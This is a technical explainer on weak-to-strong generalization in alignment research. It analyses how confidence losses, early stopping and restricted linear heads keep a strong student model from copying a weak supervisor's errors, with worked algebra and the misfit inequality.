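# Confidence losses, early stopping and capacity limits as defenses against copying a weak supervisor

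## The problem: learning the task or learning the supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained on labels from a less capable source, becomes more accurate than that source. The capable model is first pretrained on a large body of text or images, then trained on labels for a particular task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. Some of those labels are wrong. The model may still be more accurate than its labels, because pretraining has supplied most of what the task requires and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. But it may also learn to reproduce the labels, including their mistakes.

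This problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer current language models partly with human judgments of their outputs, and those judgments will become unreliable once the models surpass the people judging them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code, which a person cannot properly check. Since no superhuman model was available, the OpenAI paper introduced an experimental setup with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

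### The setup and its yardstick

The experiment has three steps. First, a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, trains on true labels for part of a dataset. Its predictions on the rest of the data are the weak labels, which are called soft if they are probabilities and hard if they are only classes. Second, a larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains only on the weak labels. Third, a fresh copy of the larger model trains on true labels. Its performance, called the strong ceiling, serves as a proxy for the best the larger model could do on the task with perfect supervision.

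All three models answer the same held-out test items, and the experimenters score them against the true answers. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as with true ones. At 0 it did no better than its supervisor, and below 0 it did worse.

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for a student built on DINO, a vision model that saw no class labels in pretraining. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42. With a different DINO model, the same supervisor produced a student at 60.7% under a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. The second student recovered more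 of its gap but was less accurate, so a higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a better student when the models differ. The measure is also useless when the gap is tiny. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, reported no results for four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

With plain training on weak labels, students in the GPT-4 family beat their supervisors in almost every setting Burns and colleagues tested. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, they usually recovered about a tenth. The problem persists with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on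 a dataset of chat preferences, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23.

### Why copying lowers the loss

It is a little odd that plain training produces any gain. Training reduces the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the weak labels, which is smallest for each label when the student's probability equals the supervisor's. Suppose the correct answer to an item is yes, but the supervisor gives yes a probability of only 0.2. A student that gives yes 0.9 has a loss of −(0.2 ln 0.9 + 0.8 ln 0.1), or about 1.86. A student that matches the supervisor's 0.2 has a loss of about 0.50, the lowest possible on this item. Lowering the loss therefore moves the first student towards the wrong answer.

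A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly on every input would have the lowest possible loss, but it would also make all of the supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of exactly 0. Burns and colleagues expect plain training on unlimited data to produce this outcome. When they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each prompt, the average PGR of plain training fell to 0.002. EleutherAI concludes that the student's gains over its supervisor depend on the student not being too good at reducing its loss.

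In practice, limited data and pretraining keep the student from simply learning to imitate the supervisor. If the task is already prominent in what the student learned during pretraining and the supervisor's quirks are not, the task is easier to learn. EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian inference: the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Formal theories attribute the student's advantage to some difference between the two models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes earlier work as assuming that the student has greater representational capacity than the supervisor, trains under heavier or differently structured regularization, or stops training before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

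This kind of copying differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized individual training examples, including any accidental mislabelings, and more data usually helps. A student that has learned a systematic error from its supervisor will repeat it on new inputs, so the mistakes show up on a separate test set. More weakly labeled data only makes the error easier to learn.

The student can start copying a weak supervisor without seeing any example twice. On the reward-modeling task, Burns and colleagues trained students for one epoch, a single pass through the data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's test accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the epoch ended.

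### Counting corrections and new errors

A student that departs from its supervisor may be correcting a mistake or making one of its own. For any student, however trained, the following holds:

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + supervisor errors corrected − new errors introduced

with each quantity taken as a share of the test items. This is only bookkeeping, but it keeps apart two effects that a single accuracy figure runs together.

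Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 700 right and the strong ceiling gets 900. One student corrects 180 of the supervisor's errors but gets 60 items wrong that the supervisor had right, for a total of 700 + 180 − 60 = 820 correct. Another student corrects 40 errors and introduces 120, for a total of 620.

| | Student with 820 correct | Student with 620 correct | Perfect copy of the supervisor |
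|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors corrected | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| New errors introduced | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Errors shared with the supervisor | 120 | 260 | 300 |
| Same answer as the supervisor | 760 | 840 | 1,000 |
| PGR | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The student with 620 correct answers shows a risk of any method that encourages a student to trust itself. It disagrees with its supervisor on 160 items, but the supervisor is right on 120 of them, so the student would have scored higher by copying.

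The table also shows how well copying can be measured by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. With two possible answers, disagreement is the student's corrections plus its new errors, while its gain in accuracy is corrections minus new errors. Agreement can therefore fall whether the student gets better or worse. High agreement is somewhat more informative, because the two models cannot share more correct answers than the supervisor has, so any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared errors. The student with 820 correct answers agrees with its supervisor on 76% of items, and the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, so they must share at least 60 errors (the actual number is 120).

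Burns and colleagues often found such an excess in plainly trained students and took it as a sign that the students were imitating their supervisors' errors. That is probably right, but shared errors alone do not establish it. The strong ceiling model in the example also gets 100 items wrong, and if the supervisor misses some of the same items, a student could share those errors without learning them from the labels. Comparing the student's answers with the ceiling model's, item by item, would show how many of the shared errors remain when a model is trained on true labels.

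*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) draws a related distinction between failures that the student inherits from its supervisor and failures that arise where the supervisor was uncertain. Either kind could produce the outcome the paper warns about, a strong model that is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots.

### Random errors and copyable errors

Two supervisors can each label 700 of 1,000 items correctly and still teach a student very different things. Suppose one makes its errors at random, so that each hard label has a 30% chance of being flipped whatever the input. The student then minimizes its expected loss by assigning probability 0.7 to the true answer on every item, and choosing the more probable class always gives the true answer. Fitting these labels therefore amounts to learning the task, provided there is enough data that the student cannot memorize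 the flips.

Now suppose the other supervisor makes copyable errors, meaning errors in a pattern that the student can predict from its own features. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 12 datasets with such errors. In one, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the false labels depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". In another, the task is to check sums, and the false labels mark a sum as correct only if the first digit of its result is one too high. They mark 37 + 15 = 62 as correct and 37 + 15 = 52 as wrong. A student trained on such labels would reach a lower loss by learning the rule than by adding correctly.

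The difference appears in experiments that hold label accuracy fixed. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels, but students improved little when the labels came from a supervisor whose answers the student's features could reproduce exactly.

Whether a student can copy an error depends on both the student and the supervisor. A mistake that depends on some feature of the input can look like noise to a student that does not represent that feature, while a richer student may learn it easily. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) formalizes this for a simplified student that keeps only the part of the labels its own features can express, so only that part of a supervisor's errors affects the result. Weighting several supervisors by their raw errors can therefore do arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than weighting them by the errors the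 student will inherit.

Real supervisors are unlikely to err at random. Weak models and the data they label often carry systematic biases, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) highlights correlations with demographic factors or with how the data were acquired. A capable student is good at finding regularities like these.

### Two directions in the student

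The problem has a simple picture inside the student. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. To find out whether the list carries some piece of information, researchers train a linear probe, which assigns a weight to every number and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of numbers (with the average over the training examples subtracted), w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts the total into a probability. When the training examples are statements marked true or false, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) calls w a truth direction. The further h lies along w, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true. A supervisor-simulating direction is built the same way, except that its weights predict the supervisor's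 likely answer.

There is decent evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from what it outputs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched without labels for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Across six models and ten datasets, answers read from that direction were on average 4% more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly.

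Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They fitted probes only on Alice prompts and then tested them on Bob prompts. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, and the best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. The researchers note that the training labels did not guarantee this result. Alice's labels are always correct, so a probe fitted to them could have learned to predict either the correct answer or the model's output.

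Weak labels favor simulating the supervisor over learning the truth. Suppose the training labels in the 1,000-item example have the same 700 right and 300 wrong. An ideal truth direction fits only the 700 correct labels, while an ideal supervisor-simulating direction fits all 1,000. Since no label favors the truth direction, a student that follows it must do so because of its pretraining or the way its training was set up. (Alignment theorists call a student that learns to simulate a human supervisor a human simulator.) Current experiments may understate the difficulty. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were not pretrained to predict smaller models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

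Probing results so far also fall short of what the term "truth direction" implies. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction varies with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities systematically labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used simple, uncontroversial statements, so its results cannot distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed". A student that relied on a direction tracking common belief would copy its supervisor's errors whenever they were also commonly believed.

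The defenses against copying fall into two groups. The first rewards the student's confidence in its own answers, chiefly through an auxiliary confidence loss, a term added to the training objective that lets the student keep its answer when the weak label differs. The second limits how closely the student can fit the weak labels. Its methods are training only a small layer on top of frozen representations (a restricted head), ending training before the student has fully fitted the labels (early stopping), and regularization, such as penalties on large weights.

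## How the auxiliary confidence loss acts on one example

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues mixes the student's own current answer into the weak label it trains on, so training no longer pulls the student all the way to the supervisor's answer. A little algebra for a single example shows the drawback that the loss protects the student's wrong answers just as well as its right ones.

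### The formula and its settings

For a question with two possible answers, let p be the student's probability of yes and w the weak label. The student's rounded answer z is 1 if p lies above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, z)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and CE(p, y) = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] is the cross-entropy of p against a target y. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses this version as its reference. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the two terms collapse into one:

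L = CE(p, (1 − α) · w + α · z)

In the earlier example, the supervisor gave the correct answer, yes, a probability of 0.2 and the student gave it 0.9. With α at 0.75, the student's target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80 instead of 0.2, so the student can keep its answer.

Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training (the warm-up). The maximum was 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also reset t for every batch so that half the examples lay above it. With batches of 32, the loss treated the 16 examples with the highest p as yes and the other 16 as no. EleutherAI, whose setup processed one example at a time, instead set t to the median of the latest 32 predictions.

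The original formula rounds every prediction, including those just above or just below the threshold t. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) incorrectly describes the threshold as a filter that admits only sufficiently confident predictions to rounding.

The code that Burns and colleagues released differs from the paper on both settings, and its documentation includes a warning that the two are not exactly the same. By default, α rises to 0.05 over the first 10% of training and then jumps to 0.5. The threshold marks as yes a share of the batch equal to the average weak label, rather than half the batch. A replication that uses these defaults tests a slightly different method from the published one.

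### Two resting points

Suppose that the student can give this one example any probability without affecting its other answers, that t stays at 0.5, that α stays constant, and that no gradient passes through z. The last assumption is not restrictive, because a rounding function has zero gradient everywhere except at its jump.

The slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is p minus the target, so each small training step moves p towards the target. The target is (1 − α)w when p is below the threshold and the student answers no, and (1 − α)w + α when p is above it and the student answers yes. For w = 0.2 and α = 0.75, these targets are 0.05 and 0.80. A student that starts at p = 0.9 settles at 0.80, while one that starts at 0.4 settles at 0.05, a more confident no than the supervisor's 0.2.

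A target can only be a resting point if it lies on its own side of the threshold. For w = 0.2, that depends on α as follows:

| α | Target while the student answers no | Target while the student answers yes | Does a yes survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes |

With α at 0.25, the student that starts at 0.9 heads for 0.40 and passes 0.5 on the way. At that point its rounded answer flips to no, the target drops to 0.15, and the disagreement is gone. In general a yes survives only if (1 − α)w + α exceeds t, which rearranges to

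w > (t − α) / (1 − α)

With t = 0.5 and α = 0.25, a yes survives only if the weak label w is above 1/3. Once α is above 0.5, this threshold is negative, so a yes survives whatever the weak label. A no survives if w is at most t/(1 − α), which is 2/3 at α = 0.25. Once α reaches 0.5, this limit is at least 1, so a no also survives any weak label.

Even when α is large, the loss has its lower minimum on the supervisor's side, because there the weak label and the rounded answer agree. At p = 0.5 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever side the student is on. It falls to 0.50 at the resting point for yes and to 0.20 at the resting point for no. A student that found the lowest possible loss on every example would therefore give all of its supervisor's answers. The student can keep disagreeing because gradient descent moves in small steps and does not climb back over the ridge at 0.5.

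### Right and wrong answers get the same protection

The formula does not include the true answer. Suppose now that the supervisor is right, with a weak label of 0.8 for a correct yes, and the student starts at 0.3. Plain training would correct the student. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the student keeps its wrong answer and becomes more confident in it. Even a weak label of 0.99 would raise the target only to about 0.25. Under these assumptions, when α is above 0.5, the weak labels can change the student's confidence but not its answer.

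Preserving the student's answers raises accuracy if, when α becomes large, the student is right more often than its supervisor on the examples where they disagree. If it is right less often, the loss preserves more errors than it prevents.

The warm-up matters because the answers of a student that has not yet trained on the task may have little to do with it. In the released code, the new classification layer starts with all its weights at zero, so the student initially assigns 0.5 to every example, and rounding gives only ties. If α were 0.75 from the first step, training would lock in whatever answers the student gave in that state. Starting with a small α lets the student first learn from the weak labels which task it should do.

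The warm-up also has a cost, since a correct disagreement has no protection until α is large enough. With t at 0.5 and w below 0.5, a yes has a resting point only when

α > (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

For w = 0.2, this means α above 0.375, which the published schedule reaches after 10% of training if the maximum is 0.75, and after 15% if it is 0.5. If the student's probability has already fallen below 0.5 by then, the loss pushes it further towards the supervisor's mistake. When the supervisor is less confident in its mistake, with w = 0.45, α only has to reach about 0.09, which takes 2.4% of training on the faster schedule. When it is more confident, with w = 0.05, α has to reach about 0.47, which takes 12.6%. The student therefore has the most time to learn the supervisor's most confident mistakes before α is high enough.

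A good schedule would raise α after the student has learned the task but before it has started copying the supervisor's errors. Early stopping depends on finding much the same moment, but it ends training there, whereas the confidence loss lets training continue with the student's answers largely fixed.

### What changes with many examples

This derivation makes simplifying assumptions, most of which don't hold for a real student. For one thing, a real student doesn't train on one example until its probability settles. Burns and colleagues trained on their language datasets for at most two epochs, so each example contributed directly to only a couple of updates. With a maximum of 0.75, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of the schedule, when the student has seen roughly a quarter of the examples. For the remaining examples, the "starting answer" is what the student has generalized from pretraining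 and from the weak labels on other examples, rather than an answer it gave before any training.

That is possible because the student uses the same parameters for every example, so an update on one changes its probabilities on others. In the simplest case, the student cannot tell a group of examples apart and always gives them all the same p. The algebra stays the same, except that w is now the group's average weak label.

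Suppose the correct answer is yes for the whole group, and the supervisor flips 30% of its hard labels at random, so the average weak label is 0.7. If α is 0.25, a student that wrongly answers no has a target of 0.525, which is just above the threshold, so the weak labels eventually correct it. If α is 0.75, its target is 0.175 and it stays wrong. Now suppose the supervisor gets the whole group wrong, as it might with a copyable error. The average weak label is then 0, and a student that correctly answers yes keeps its answer only if α is above 0.5. An α that large also prevents mostly correct labels from fixing the student's own mistakes.

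Real examples are related but not interchangeable. The theory of self-training addresses whether related examples pull an answer in the right direction.

The moving threshold also breaks the rule about α = 0.5. Suppose a batch of four examples has student probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The student's answer is yes on all four, but t has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8 to split the batch in half, so the last two count as no. If the weak label for the example at 0.7 is 0.2, its target with α at 0.75 is 0.05, and the loss pushes the student from yes toward no. The loss therefore preserves an example's rank within the batch rather than the student's yes or no. If t rose to 0.85, the resting point at 0.80 would also fall below the threshold, and a yes would survive only with a weak label above 0.4.

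### Ancestors and variants

The idea of rewarding confidence comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added a penalty on the entropy of a classifier's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two answers it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Such a penalty is useful if the classes form separate clusters, so that a confident classifier has to draw its boundary through the gaps between them. Grandvalet and Bengio gave the unlabeled examples an adjustable weight, partly to limit the harm when this assumption fails.

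Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, applied the idea to examples with unreliable labels. Their "hard bootstrapping" trains an image model towards a mixture of the given label and the model's own most probable class, which is the confidence loss without the adaptive threshold. For decisions about whether an object is present, they rounded the model's probability at a fixed 0.5. Their "soft bootstrapping" leaves the probabilities unrounded. They treated the two as settings of one temperature parameter, which sets how much the model's prediction is sharpened before it enters the target.

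Reed and colleagues expected this to work because a wrong label will usually clash with what the model predicts for similar inputs. They also warned that too much skepticism towards the labels could produce a "delusional agent". Their reasoning suits missing or accidental labels better than it suits a weak supervisor, whose copyable errors are consistent across similar inputs and so don't clash with the model's predictions for them. *L2B* (2022) criticized the method for being sensitive to its mixing weight and for applying the same weight to every example. The resting points suggest that the method is sensitive because the label determines an isolated answer when the weight is below 0.5, and the model determines it when the weight is above 0.5.

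EleutherAI derived the entropy penalty from the confidence loss by using p itself, unrounded, in place of z. The result is

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · H(p)

Here the extra term acts as an entropy penalty only if the gradient flows through both copies of p. If the code blocks the gradient through the target, the term pulls the student towards the value it already has, so it has no effect.

Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy term. They describe it in their appendix as a loss that pushes p away from 0.5, but the formula they give, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), has the wrong sign. It is minus the entropy, which is lowest at p = 0.5, so minimizing it would make the student less confident. This is most likely a slip in the write-up, and EleutherAI's version has the right sign. The squared-distance term printed beside it, −(p − 0.5)², is correct, since it is lowest at p = 0 and p = 1.

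Their product loss works differently. It multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1:

target = pw / [pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

No gradient passes through this target. The table compares the variants on the running example, with w = 0.2. Variants that weight the two terms use α = 0.75 for the auxiliary term and 0.25 for the weak label.

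| Variant | Where p can settle | What the student needs in order to keep a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded answer, t = 0.5 | 0.05 or 0.80 | A start above 0.5 |
| Entropy penalty | About 0.015 or 0.86 | A start above about 0.67 |
| Squared distance from 0.5 | About 0.06 | Not possible at this weight |
| Product of probabilities | Towards 0 | Not possible |

The entropy penalty is nearly flat around p = 0.5, so it has almost no effect on a student that only leans towards yes. With α at 0.5, it could not keep the student's answer at yes, while the rounded answer still could. The squared distance is even weaker at equal weights and would need an α of about 0.85 to create a resting point for yes.

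Under the product loss, a weak label below 0.5 always puts the target below the student's current p, because multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-odds. With a weak label of 0.2, a student at 0.9 gets a target of 0.69, and the target keeps falling towards 0 as the student follows it. A confident student moves slowly, since the gap to the target is 0.21 at 0.9, compared with 0.70 in plain training, and only 0.03 at 0.99. For an example in isolation, any benefit must therefore come from stopping training before the student loses its confidence. Burns and colleagues also tried a geometric mean of the two probabilities, which gave no improvement. This may be because that target settles exactly at w, as in plain training.

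Another of EleutherAI's variants leaves out the examples on which the student is already confident, with the cutoff set at the median confidence of the weak labels. An excluded example neither pulls the student's answer towards the weak label nor reinforces it, although updates on other examples can still change that answer.

It is also possible to change the part of the loss that contains the weak label. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) combines the auxiliary term with reverse cross-entropy, in which the student's and supervisor's probabilities swap roles:

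−[p ln w + (1 − p) ln(1 − w)]

For a weak label of w = 0.2 and a student at 0.9, reverse cross-entropy pulls the student's log-odds down by about 0.12, compared with 0.70 for ordinary cross-entropy. When it is combined with the student's rounded answer at α = 0.75, a yes that survives drifts all the way to 1 and a no drifts all the way to 0. The Bregman paper combines reverse and ordinary cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence, defined as 1 minus the label's entropy divided by the largest possible entropy. A weak label of 0.5 therefore scores 0, and one of 0.2 scores about 0.28. A preset share of the examples counts as low-confidence. Unlike the auxiliary term, which depends on the student's confidence, this rule depends on the supervisor's.

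### The class-balance prior

Setting the threshold at the median builds in a prior that half the answers are yes and half are no, so the student doesn't have to learn this from the labels. If t were fixed at 0.5 and α were above 0.5, a student that started by answering yes to everything could keep doing so, because each of those answers would be stable. The median threshold prevents this especially bad outcome by counting half of those answers as no.

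Burns and colleagues could make this assumption because they had balanced their datasets, dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55% of the data. Even so, it holds only approximately for each batch. A random batch of 32 from perfectly balanced data contains exactly 16 positives only about 14% of the time. If it contains 19, the threshold will label at least three of them negative, even if the student ranks every example correctly. Unbalanced data would produce many more errors. In a batch of 32 with three positives, the rule would label 16 examples positive, at least 13 of them wrongly, and with α at 0.75 it would give each of those a target of at least 0.75.

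For such data, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the expected share of each class from the weak labels, as their released code does. That removes the assumption of equal classes but introduces the supervisor's bias. If a supervisor answers yes 70% of the time when the truth is yes half the time, the threshold will count close to 70% of the student's predictions as yes. The auxiliary term then passes one of the supervisor's systematic errors to the student, even though its purpose is to make the student less dependent on the supervisor.

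Open-ended generation has no obvious equivalent of the rule, and Burns and colleagues consider the balancing practical only when there are few classes. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. How often each token should appear is unknown because the right choice depends on the text before it, and most tokens are too rare in any one batch to supply a useful threshold. Training could drop the balancing and round to the most probable token, but this would remove the safeguard against degenerate answers. It might also reinforce the student's phrasing without improving its ability to distinguish true answers from false ones, since two correct answers can share hardly any words.

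Burns and colleagues suggest that the product loss might be adaptable to generation tasks, since it needs no statistics from other examples in the batch. On an isolated example, though, it can only delay the model's move to the supervisor's answer.

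## Theory of restricted heads: errors the student cannot express

A restricted head makes some copying of the supervisor impossible, whereas a confidence loss only makes copying less likely. The student trains only one layer, usually a linear one, and cannot reproduce any pattern in the weak labels that this layer cannot express. This can raise accuracy if those patterns are the supervisor's errors, but the layer may also be unable to express some of the patterns in the correct labels.

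### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for tasks with a numerical answer, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. They measure every error as a squared difference, averaged over all the inputs the student might face. The student has a fixed set of functions available and, after training, uses the one closest to the supervisor's. If this set is convex and contains the true function, then

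student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. The theorem holds whatever function the supervisor's answers follow.

Training makes the misfit as small as possible, yet a larger remaining misfit guarantees a larger gain. This is because the remaining misfit is the part of the supervisor's answers that the student could not fit, and a student that can express the whole truth can do so without that part.

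A set of functions is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. Linear heads on frozen representations satisfy this, because averaging the outputs of two heads gives the same result as averaging their weights:

λ(w₁ · h) + (1 − λ)(w₂ · h) = (λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂) · h

for any λ between 0 and 1. This works only because both heads read the same h. If training also changes the representations, each student has its own h, and usually no single network of the same size produces the average of their outputs.

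Without convexity, the inequality can fail badly. Suppose a student can answer only 0 or 1. If the true answer is 0 and the supervisor gives 0.6, the student's closest answer is 1. The squared error rises from 0.36 for the supervisor to 1 for the student, even though the student can express the truth and the misfit is 0.16.

### The proof as a projection

The proof treats each function as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. Let s be the supervisor, t the truth and p the student. Since p is the point in the student's set closest to s, it is the projection of s onto that set.

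Now move from p a small fraction u of the way towards t. Both points lie in the set and the set is convex, so the new point also lies in it and cannot be closer to s than p is:

|s − p|² − 2u (s − p)·(t − p) + u² |t − p|² ≥ |s − p|²

The dot product is the average, over inputs, of the product of the two differences. Cancelling |s − p|² and dividing by u leaves

2 (s − p)·(t − p) ≤ u |t − p|²

This holds however small u is, so the dot product cannot be positive. In geometric terms, the lines from p to s and from p to t meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Expanding the squared distance between supervisor and truth gives

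|s − t|² = |s − p|² + |t − p|² − 2 (s − p)·(t − p)

The last term is never negative, so |s − t|² is at least |s − p|² + |t − p|², which means the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error. If the head is linear and its weights have no limit, the student could also have moved from p directly away from t. The angle is then exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit.

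### An example with three coordinates

Suppose that every function of interest is a weighted sum of three uncorrelated features of the input, each with an average square of 1. The average squared difference between two functions is then the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The student's frozen representation contains the first two features but not the third.

Let the truth be (1, 0, 0) and the supervisor (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The supervisor gives the first feature too little weight and puts weight on two irrelevant features. Its error is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38. The closest function available to the student is (0.8, 0.3, 0), so the misfit is 0.5² = 0.25. The student's error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, which equals 0.38 − 0.25.

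The whole gain comes from the third weight. The student fully copies the spurious 0.3 and the shortfall of 0.2 in the first weight, because it can express both and doing so lowers its loss.

The next two rows of the table each change one thing about this example. The student ends up at (0.8, 0.3, 0) every time.

| Truth | Supervisor | Supervisor error | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
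| (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

With the supervisor at (0.8, 0.3, 0), the student can copy all of the supervisor's errors. It fits the labels perfectly, so there is no misfit and no gain. With the truth at (1, 0, 0.5), the third feature matters and the supervisor weights it correctly. The student cannot express that feature, so the restriction raises the error from 0.13 to 0.38.

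A linear head therefore removes whatever part of the supervisor's answers its features cannot express. It corrects a supervisor error that lies in that part, keeps every error within its reach, and throws away truth that only the supervisor could express. Let s′ and t′ be the parts of the supervisor's answers and of the truth that lie out of reach. For a linear head with unrestricted weights,

student error = supervisor error − misfit + 2 s′·t′

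If s′ and t′ are uncorrelated, the student improves on the supervisor by the full misfit, even when it cannot express the whole truth. The restriction does harm when 2 s′·t′ exceeds the misfit, for example when the truth is (1, 0, 0.5).

The misfit alone does not show which of these has happened, because it is 0.25 both when the student improves on the supervisor by 0.25 and when it falls behind by the same amount. Charikar and colleagues raise the idea of looking for supervisors that produce a large misfit, but this is only safe if the student can express the truth.

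A student may not improve on its supervisor even if its strong ceiling is better than the supervisor. If the truth is (1, 0, 0.3) and the supervisor is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), the supervisor's error is 0.13. The same student would have an error of 0.09 if trained on true labels, but its error is 0.22 when trained on the weak labels.

### What a real head can reach

In a real model, it is harder to tell which errors the head can express. A linear head with 4,096 input features can usually fit any labels on 4,096 training examples, including the supervisor's errors, but it will not necessarily repeat those errors on new inputs.

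*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) splits a model's representation into two parts. The principal part contains the components whose statistics in the training sample closely match those of the whole population. The head can use the remainder to memorize training labels, but what it learns that way has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. The student therefore repeats a supervisor's error on new inputs only if it can express that error through its principal representation.

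In the worked example, one feature of the student's representation equals the true answer, y, which has an average square of 1. The supervisor's corresponding feature mixes y with unrelated noise, ζ, and everything else in both representations is noise spread over many dimensions. When the signal makes up 60% of the supervisor's feature, the supervisor learns to predict about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with an error of 0.4² + 0.49², or about 0.40. The student fits these labels almost perfectly in training, including their noise, but on new inputs it predicts about 0.6y, with an error of 0.16.

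In this example, the misfit is close to zero on the training data but about 0.24 on new inputs, which matches the gain. Applying the misfit inequality therefore requires measuring the misfit on inputs that the student has not trained on.

The student copies the supervisor's underestimate, because 0.6y is as easy for it to express as y. On a yes-or-no task where only the sign counts, this would be harmless. The student would be right on every input, and the supervisor on about 78% of them. The random 30% label flips discussed earlier are also harmless, because they shrink the average label without changing its sign.

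In this theory, the supervisor's mistakes come mainly from what its principal representation cannot express. The student repeats the mistakes that fall within its own principal representation. Xue and colleagues measured this overlap without using task labels, and their measure correlated strongly with the student's test error across eight datasets. It requires access to the supervisor's internal representations, so it could not be used in this form with a human supervisor.

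### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each starts from a strictly convex function ψ, whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The divergence between x and y is the height of the curve at x above the tangent drawn at y:

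D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

This is zero when x equals y and positive otherwise. If ψ(x) = x², it works out to (x − y)², the squared error. If ψ is minus the entropy, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The KL divergence of a prediction q from a target p is the cross-entropy of q against p, minus the entropy of p. Since the truth has a fixed entropy, any reduction in the KL divergence from the truth reduces the cross-entropy by the same amount.

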